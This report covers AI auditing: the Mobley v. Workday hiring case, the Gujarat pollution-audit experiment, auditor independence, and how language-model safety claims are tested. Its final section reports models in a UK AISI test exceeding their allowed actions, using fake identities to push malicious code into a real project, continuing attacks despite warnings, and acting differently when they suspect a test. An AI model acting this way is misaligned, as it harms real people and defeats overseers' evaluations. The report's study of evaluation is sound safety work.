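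The case concerns three tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and an applicant's materials, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The other two, Spotlight and Fetch, came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Mobley's complaint also mentions pymetrics' tests, which he says Workday built into its screening. Workday told the court that its connector for such tests only gives employers access to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence for this.

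Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says each customer chooses which features to turn on and how to configure them, and that the customer's own recruiters and managers decide whom to reject.

### When a vendor is its customer's agent

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but allowed a revised version to go ahead that July. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Lin held in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a company can become an employer's agent by taking over a job that employers traditionally do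 themselves, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether a person or a program does the job.

Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its product plays no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers the rejections is not an agent either. But Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools themselves recommended some applicants and rejected others.

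At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer who didn't know would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable if the vendor could not be liable as an agent.

She rejected two of Mobley's other arguments. She held that Workday was not an employment agency, because agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

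At this stage, a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case. Mobley relied largely on the number and speed of his rejections, including one that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests automation, but a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required licence, could also reject someone at night.

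A hundred rejections are stronger evidence when similar applicants succeed more often. If each application had a 5% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, about 0.6% of people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. If the chance were 2%, about 13% would. The employers have the records needed to calculate the actual success rate.

### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To be covered, a person must have had their application scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI without being recommended, and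 the AI must have either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. The order excludes people whom the software screened only on criteria the employer chose, which follows from the spreadsheet example.

Workday argued that it does not make recommendations, so nobody could belong to this group. Lin pointed out that its website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" and said that a "low" score from Candidate Skills Match could count as a refusal to recommend. She left open whether a "good" or "fair" score could count too.

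The order's only immediate effect was to let the applicants notify others about the case. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that hundreds of millions of people might be able to join. The 1.1 billion includes rejections in which AI played no part. In July 2025 the court added applicants assessed by HiredScore's tools, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined.

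### Why the bias tests stayed secret

The applicants asked for the data from Workday's own bias testing. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request because attorney-client privilege protected the data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Strydom reports that the ruling concerned the testing of Candidate Skills Match and that this part of it still stands.

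Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of a court case if they were made to get or give legal advice. It does not normally protect the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a tool's pass rates by emailing them to its lawyer. The applicants argued that test data were such facts.

Beeler disagreed because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests, so handing the data over could reveal the lawyers' thinking. Favro, in *AI Governance*, calls this a "striking development", since the court could have treated the data as ordinary facts. Workday had also limited access to people who needed the tests to give legal advice, and had not submitted the data to a regulator. Beeler accepted that the data could help prove the applicants' case, even if they were "not the best evidence", but privilege protects evidence even when it is useful.

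A vendor has a legitimate reason to test its tool through lawyers. If rivals and opponents in court could obtain every bad result, the vendor might prefer not to look for problems, as O'Neil found when companies' lawyers turned down her audits. Legal privilege lets the vendor find a fault, get advice and fix it, but it also lets the vendor withhold unfavourable results from customers using the tool.

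The applicants argued that Workday had given up its privilege over its bias tests by using them to its advantage, since it had published an "AI Fact Sheet" saying that it tests for bias. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough to give up the privilege. A vendor can therefore tell buyers that it tests for bias and still keep the results secret in court, though Workday would probably lose the privilege if it used the results to defend itself in the case. Buyers can infer little about the results from the secrecy, because a company may also withhold good results to avoid having to disclose others.

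Maatman and colleagues, writing for the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies that use AI in hiring to structure their bias testing the same way. If companies do this, applicants may find it as hard to see their tests as the vendor's. A test that a company publishes to comply with New York City's law would be much harder to keep secret.

Beeler did order Workday to hand over documents about its own workforce, because the company uses the same AI tools as its customers. These include its EEO-1 reports, in which large American employers count their staff by job category, race and sex. The reports may help show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but they don't show how the software scored applicants.

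### Who controls the applicants' records

The applicants also wanted the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. These records are on Workday's servers, but under its standard contract the customer "owns all right, title and interest" to its content (quoted in CDF Labor Law, 2026). In discovery, a party must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control".

By May 2025, Workday had confirmed that it could see which customers had turned on AI features and, with a customer's consent, which score Candidate Skills Match had given an applicant. Its contracts also allowed it to access confidential data under a court order. But Beeler ruled a year later that this exception did not give Workday control of the data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Lin then asked Beeler to consider whether Workday possessed the data. According to Strydom, Beeler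 concluded in July 2026 that it did not, because the data was in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts barred it from freely accessing.

The applicants can still subpoena the records from the employers, which are not part of the case. Some employers responded by telling the applicants to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work out a solution.

The applicants' lawyers caused some of the delay. They received a customer list from Workday on 7 October 2025, but had not subpoenaed any outside company by mid-January, two days before their motion for a class action was due. Lin wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. She cancelled the deadline and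 told them to explain the delay.

| Evidence | Who has it | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of customers | Workday | Workday gave the applicants a list in October 2025 |
| Bias tests of Candidate Skills Match | Workday | Privileged |
| Applicants' records and outcomes | Each employer, in accounts on Workday's servers | Workday need not produce them, but the applicants can subpoena employers |
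| Reports on Workday's own workforce | Workday | The court ordered Workday to produce them |

### What neither side can show alone

Workday used the gaps in the evidence in two filings on 10 November 2026. One opposes the applicants' request for nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue separately. As Bot Mutiny summarises the filings, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. (Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age.)

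Workday also says that the applicants' statements describe dealings with 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If those counts are right, more than 80% of these employers were not using the disputed tools, which is a serious problem for a claim that the tools caused the rejections.

Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that used the tool and employers that didn't. This argument is weaker because people join a case like this after employers turn them down. Suppose an employer using the tool advances 20 of 100 younger applicants and 10 of 100 older ones, while an employer without it advances 20 of 100 from each group. The impact ratio for older applicants is 0.5 with the tool and 1.0 without it, yet the older applicants rejected by each employer would report the same outcome. A useful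 comparison needs the pass rates of all applicants, by age, with and without the tool.

An employer can calculate an impact ratio for its own applicants, but it may not be able to explain a low one. Candidate Skills Match compares an application with the employer's job posting, so a gap could come from the model or from a posting that asks for skills older applicants rarely list. The employer also can't see whether other customers have the same gap. Workday can study the model and run it on sample applications, but without its customers' records it can't calculate how real applicants fared. Showing that the tool causes a disparity across employers requires both the model and the records. An employer could secure some of this access in its contract before buying.

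Workday argues that a court would have to examine the employers' decisions job by job. Results in the pymetrics study varied greatly between positions, which gives that argument some support. But the study also found that a favourable average can hide large gaps, so separate analyses could help the applicants too. Lin held in 2025 that differences between employers do not rule out a collective case if the system as a whole has a disparate impact. She will hear both of Workday's November motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. She will examine the evidence more strictly than she did in 2025.

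### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The applicants cannot expect much help from federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies not to rely on disparate impact when enforcing civil rights laws (Executive Order 14281), according to HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination*. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in its memo, calling the Uniform Guidelines an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The office's opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind the courts.

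Federal enforcement over AI hiring tools was already thin, so the change matters less for them than it might seem. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI. But it had filed a brief supporting Mobley.

Private lawsuits can continue because the order did not change the statutes. Mobley's age claim faces a separate legal risk, because two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin disagrees, and those rulings do not bind a court in California, but a higher court could adopt their reading on appeal.

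State law provides another route for claims. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In Connecticut, a law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. This gives employers there a stronger reason to find out how a vendor's software treats their applicants.

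In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, two job applicants are seeking information without having to prove discrimination. They argue that Eightfold, which scores applicants for employers, is a consumer reporting agency, like a company that compiles credit reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires such agencies to show people their files on request and investigate information they dispute. If the argument succeeds, applicants could see what information the vendor holds about them and correct errors in it. One person's file would not show whether the tool treats groups differently, but it could reveal a mistake that an impact ratio would not.

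## What changes when the audited company does not choose or pay the auditor

Lawsuits like *Mobley* take years and involve few vendors, so most buyers have to rely on audits. In the hiring audits described so far, from HireVue's to those posted in New York, the vendor or the employer chose the auditor and usually paid for the audit. The best evidence on how that arrangement affects audit reports comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in which half the factories stopped choosing and paying their auditors.

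### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court in Gujarat, India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit to the state regulator every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke.

The scheme already had several of the protections that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and required their members to have degrees in relevant subjects. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report.

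Even so, auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

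The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them to hire auditors as before and randomly chose 233 for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
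- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat measurements backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also did backchecks at a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The table compares the two groups. Its first two rows are approximate because they combine estimates from the paper.

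| | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Excess of compliant readings in the audits | 29 points | 5 points |
| Smoke particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke particle readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

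An auditor and a college measured on different days, so honest readings would sometimes differ, but the differences would go in both directions. At plants that hired their own auditors, the errors heavily favoured the plant. These auditors seem to have invented many readings just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance.

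Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. The improvement therefore can't have come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters.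 They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity unless it was far over the limit.

### Which parts of the package worked

The experiment shows that the four changes worked together, but not how much each contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in other industries, cites the experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when they are paid from a pool of money distributed by the government. But the researchers who ran the experiment had raised the money for it themselves, and the source of payment was only one of the changes.

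There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. When accuracy pay began, pollution reported by assigned auditors jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. There was no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that accuracy pay mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors hired by plants also became more accurate after a backcheck at one of those plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

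Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would have been weak alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would attract business even if they were sometimes checked. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. The experiment therefore doesn't show that central payment alone would work for an AI regulator.

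### How far this carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors knew exactly what to measure, where in the plant to measure it, and what the limit was. Some claims about AI tools are nearly as easy to check. A second auditor could recalculate impact ratios from the original applicant records, or rerun a stored model on the same data. These rechecks could be more exact than a pollution backcheck, because smoke changes from day to day and a stored scoring model normally doesn't. If a regulator rechecked a random one in five audits, an auditor who falsified ten would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked.

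Backchecks can expose false numbers, but they don't help when an auditor accurately measures something uninformative. BABL AI's pooled ratios for pymetrics were accurate, so they would have passed a backcheck. An auditor with no ties to pymetrics could lawfully have published them too. Assigning auditors would remove the client's influence over whether to pool results, but someone would still have to require results for each position.

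AI auditors are also harder to swap than Gujarat's auditors, who all did the same job. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) surveyed 152 people connected with AI auditing, of whom 56 had worked on an audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. A random draw could assign a face recognition specialist to audit a hospital's sepsis alarm. The survey was small and mostly American. It was also carried out before New York began enforcing its law, so common methods may have spread since. A regulator could also limit mismatches by drawing at random from a short list of auditors qualified for the type of tool.

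Making reports more honest might change little without penalties like those in Gujarat. In the survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the audited organisation did not make, and 28 of 43 had no commitment from the organisation to fix problems by a set time. New York's law does not require anyone to act on a bad ratio, so assigning auditors there would give the public better information without directly forcing anyone to improve a tool.

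### Proposals for AI auditors

Raji and colleagues compared 13 existing audit systems, covering areas from children's toys to nursing homes. In nine of them, the audited party selects and pays the auditor. Six of those nine are supposed to be independent, and all six require some form of accreditation, in which a recognised body approves the auditor.

One proposal is for a regulator or accreditation body to choose AI auditors, or for a central fund to pay them. It includes an oversight board that could discipline auditors, require rotation and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. A register would hold a summary of every audit, so that a company could not hide a bad one. The proposal depends on the board being independent, and someone has to pay for it. For the audit reform in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated a cost of $1,300 per plant and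 a benefit of $7,300 from cleaner air and water.

The evidence supports training auditors more strongly than licensing them. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent. Studies of stricter licensing for accountants and dentists found little or no gain in quality, and licensing can reduce the supply of auditors. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation through a professional body.

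Accreditation was among the least popular of the 13 policies that Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked people to rank, although the researchers think it is worth considering. They warn that it could become a rubber stamp or exclude journalists and campaign groups. Excluding them would be a serious loss, since reporters carried out the COMPAS audit. A law could avoid this by requiring accreditation only for mandatory audits, leaving anyone free to test a product from outside.

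### ISO/IEC 42006

International standards take a narrower approach. ISO/IEC 42001 describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and risk assessments that an organisation uses to govern its AI. Companies can hire a certification body to confirm that they meet the standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those bodies. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds rules specific to AI, notably on what auditors need to know and how they carry out the audit.

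The general standard requires certification bodies to manage conflicts of interest and bars them from certifying a management system they recently helped design. It also treats payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality. But the client still chooses and pays the certification body. Gujarat's auditors had to meet competence rules too, but they still invented readings.

A certificate covers how the vendor manages AI, so it is evidence about the vendor's procedures. A vendor could hold one and still sell a tool with an impact ratio of 0.6, as long as it had assessed and documented the risk as the standard requires.

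### The case for auditors paid by their clients

In finance, companies normally pay their own auditors, and few people dismiss all company accounts as worthless because of it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI auditing follow that model. It would count an auditor paid by the client as independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Possible safeguards include legal liability for false assurance, a ban on selling the client other services, and selection of auditors by the government. New York's law includes a version of the ban in its definition of independence, but not liability or government selection. The researchers work for BABL AI, which sells audits under that law, so they have a stake in whether auditors paid by their clients count as independent.

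They also suggest that the company run its own tests and the auditor check the evidence, because auditors who do the testing are poorly placed to judge their own work. This would make large audits cheaper. They acknowledge that testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping. A company that runs the tests also controls what the auditor sees.

The history of financial auditing gives this model only partial support. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron and also earned consulting fees from it. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and Raji and colleagues report that many people blame Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client. Andersen's reputation and its exposure to lawsuits did not prevent this. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and according to research that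 Raji and colleagues cite, its inspections improved audits by driving weaker firms out. Public companies still pay their own auditors under this system, as audited companies do in New York, but New York has no such inspections.

Reputation works best at keeping auditors honest when the people who rely on a report also choose who writes it. In Gujarat the plants chose their own auditors, so auditors could make money by being lenient. If AI buyers refused reports from auditors they did not trust, vendors would have a reason to hire strict ones. But buyers need to see an auditor's past work to judge the auditor, and when Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for links, only 4 provided one to any results. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, explained why: "I can't demand [disclosure]. [Clients] simply won't hire me."

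Liability has a similar weakness. Holding an auditor responsible requires showing that the report fell below an accepted standard, which is difficult when most auditors use their own methods. For example, an auditor who pooled data from many employers could point out that the city allowed it.

Rotating auditors loses expertise, since a new auditor may need months to understand a complicated system. Studies of rotation in finance have found few clear benefits, but an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive.

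Auditors can be strictly separated from the companies they audit without losing access. Among auditors hired by the company they audited, 58% told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that they lacked data or technical access they needed, compared with 50% of those with no contract. The groups were too small for the difference to mean much, but being hired by the company clearly did not guarantee access. In Gujarat, the law required plants to have an audit, so an assigned auditor could still enter to take measurements.

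### The allegations against Delve

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that venture capital, traditional audit firms and standards bodies will largely shape AI auditing. In a related market, Delve, a start-up once valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies obtain certificates and reports on data security and privacy to show their customers.

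Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that an anonymous Substack post accused Delve of producing identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and passing certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputes this and says the reports look alike because they follow standard industry templates. Several customers said they were moving to its rivals. Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, cut ties with it.

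The allegations are unproven and do not concern AI fairness. The departing customers show that a company in this market can lose business when its reputation suffers, but they left after an anonymous post, not a routine check. Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, and a backcheck would be more informative. An outside examiner could pick some reports at random and ask each company to demonstrate the security controls its report describes.

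## Safety claims for language models

A business that buys a product built on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions) usually depends on two companies. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. The vendor builds a product on it, adding its own instructions, filters and often a search through the buyer's documents. The buyer receives evidence about both the model and the product, but much of it covers only one or the other.

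| What the buyer receives | Who stands behind it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | The developer's own safety tests of one model | How the vendor's finished product behaves |
| Benchmark scores | The developer or an outside tester | Answers to a fixed set of questions | Answers to the buyer's questions |
| Security certificate | An audit firm, usually hired by the certified company | How that company protects data | Whether the answers are true or fair |
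| Product claims | The vendor | The finished product | Often, the test behind the claim |

System cards can disclose more of a model's faults than brochures do. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, a model it released in June 2026, rates its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and better than that of other developers' models. The card also says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions" to achieve a user's goals. In a risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. But a system card is still an internal audit, in which the developer chooses the tests and decides what to publish.

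A developer's safety tests of a language model may not apply to a vendor's product built on it. A model that refuses to recommend drug doses to the public may recommend them once a vendor tells it that it is assisting doctors. A vendor's filter can also block harmful answers from the model. A vendor making a safety claim about its product therefore has to test the product itself, and test it again when the developer changes the model.

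### How often models guess

Outsiders can check some claims about language models without anyone's permission. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and records whether they answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the combined number of wrong answers and declined questions.

In autumn 2026 the firm found that some suppliers' models guessed much more often than others'. A vendor's choice of model can therefore matter a great deal for a product that answers factual questions.

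The hallucination rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a 50% rate doesn't mean that half of its answers are false. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 10 of the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%. A second model answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 60. Its rate is only 20%, but it gives more wrong answers than the first. A buyer needs both the hallucination rate and the share of correct answers. Neither figure predicts how often a hospital's summarising software will invent a diagnosis, since that software works from a patient's record and not from memory.

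### The argument over access

Artificial Analysis could do this with black-box access, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction and have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a rare failure, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase.

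Black-box testers can't study a model separately from the filters around it, so they may not know whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter that the vendor could remove. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the fault the questions were meant to expose.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, which is faster and more reliable than trial and error. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity, or train the model a little further to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, training data and internal test results. To limit leaks, they suggest that auditors either run their analyses remotely, without being able to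 copy the weights, or work in a secure room.

Cen and Alur instead considered what access every audited company should have to give. They chose black-box access as the minimum partly because its results undeniably come from the system under test, whereas other evidence is less conclusive. The same test also works on models built in different ways, is cheap enough to repeat after each update, and doesn't expose the developer's code or data.

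Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test to decide when an auditor needs more than queries. The auditor first decides what to presume, as a court presumes innocence, and how strong the evidence must be to overturn that presumption. Suppose a vendor claims that at most 2% of its product's answers contain a serious error, and a tester checks 500 random answers. If the tester presumes the claim is true and allows a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting it, 16 or more errors would overturn it. If the vendor must instead prove the claim, with the same 5% risk of wrongly accepting it, the tester can find no more than four errors. A result of 5 to 15 errors would neither overturn the claim under the first rule nor prove it under the second. Once the auditor has set the presumption and the standard of proof, it can work out whether queries alone could supply the evidence.

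The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because neither presents black-box tests as enough for every audit. Such tests suit claims about how often something happens on inputs the tester can sample, like the 2% claim above. Casper and colleagues' objections are stronger when a developer claims that something will never happen, or that a model behaves well for the right reasons.

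Later evidence about large models supports them on that second kind of claim. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without saying so in its written reasoning, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. A tester who saw only the model's answers and written reasoning would have missed this.

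Some checks also require records that only the developer holds. Anthropic's models reached real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The company then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Outsiders can't repeat the review without the transcripts, and they would also want to know how often Claude misses misconduct by Claude models.

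### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models with the developers' cooperation. In July 2026 it tested whether seven models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times, giving the models internet access, with the developers' filters against hacking disabled, to measure the models' maximum capability.

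In 10 of those runs, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to push for its acceptance. A human maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

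AISI published its report a week after discovering the incident and acknowledged its own mistakes. It had no system designed to monitor the runs in real time, and in some runs its instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution. Those instructions may have led the models to try other approaches, but some models misbehaved even with correct instructions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). This isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, because the test was unusually permissive and the runs weren't independent, since one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on its general-release model, Fable 5, would have flagged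 the behaviour immediately.

The outside test still found something that the developer had not. Anthropic said it had never seen a model use this kind of deception against real people in an earlier incident or an internal evaluation. AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

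| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The system card rated Mythos 5 about level with Opus 4.8, but here their rates were 60% and 8%. The card could still be right, since it summarises many kinds of behaviour. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it reached its text-length limit in 153 of 200 runs. But an overall rating can hide a large difference in one behaviour, much as pymetrics' pooled ratios hid the gaps at single positions.

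AISI also compared models' actions with their answers. It recreated the incident with simulated responses and either let each model continue or asked it about the situation. Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The gap was smaller for some models when AISI changed the question. Asking a chatbot whether it would do something harmful therefore gives a buyer weak evidence of what it would do in the middle of a long task.

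Tests by Anthropic and AISI suggest that a warning is much more likely to stop Mythos 5 from carrying out an attack if it comes before the model has committed to a plan. When Anthropic replayed the run from early points, the model began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. AISI started its replays later, when the model was about to submit the code, and added up to 16 clarifications that the target was real. The model continued in every sample. Anthropic also found that the model rarely stopped once an attack was under way, even with clearer information.

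### When a model suspects a test

Newer Claude models did far better in AISI's scenarios. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. In their written reasoning, the newer models mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

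Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of an auditor's runs, the auditor will see misbehaviour in 1% of them. If it rarely suspects a test in ordinary work, it will misbehave there close to 10% of the time.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of models suspecting that they are being tested. Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, which would normally put the upper limit on its true failure rate at about 1%. If it had suspected nothing in only 30 of those runs, the limit for its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test would be about 10%. Nobody can reliably count such runs from the model's written reasoning, because it may suspect a test without writing that down. AISI's data can't show whether Opus 5.5 behaved well because it suspected a test or would have done so anyway.

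A different kind of suspicion can make a model look worse than it is. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may take actions that it would avoid if it treated the victims as real. GPT-6 Astra stated that the results it received from its tools were fabricated in 89% of AISI's runs, so its 32% rate may overstate how it would behave with real targets. (The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.)

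AISI nonetheless recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that one of its models showed apparent awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, even though this traffic was real use. A model that says it is in a simulation may therefore still harm real people.

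Records of actual use avoid part of the problem, since they don't require a test that looks like real work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release can't be the main means of control, and that control should depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. However, some failures then affect real people before anyone detects them.

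### Checking which model the buyer gets

Even a sound audit is of little use if the vendor later serves a different model. The simplest protection is version pinning, in which the vendor requests a fixed, dated version from the model's developer instead of the newest one. Pinning takes little effort until the developer retires that version. But the buyer has to trust both companies to keep to it, and pinning doesn't stop the vendor from changing its own instructions or filters.

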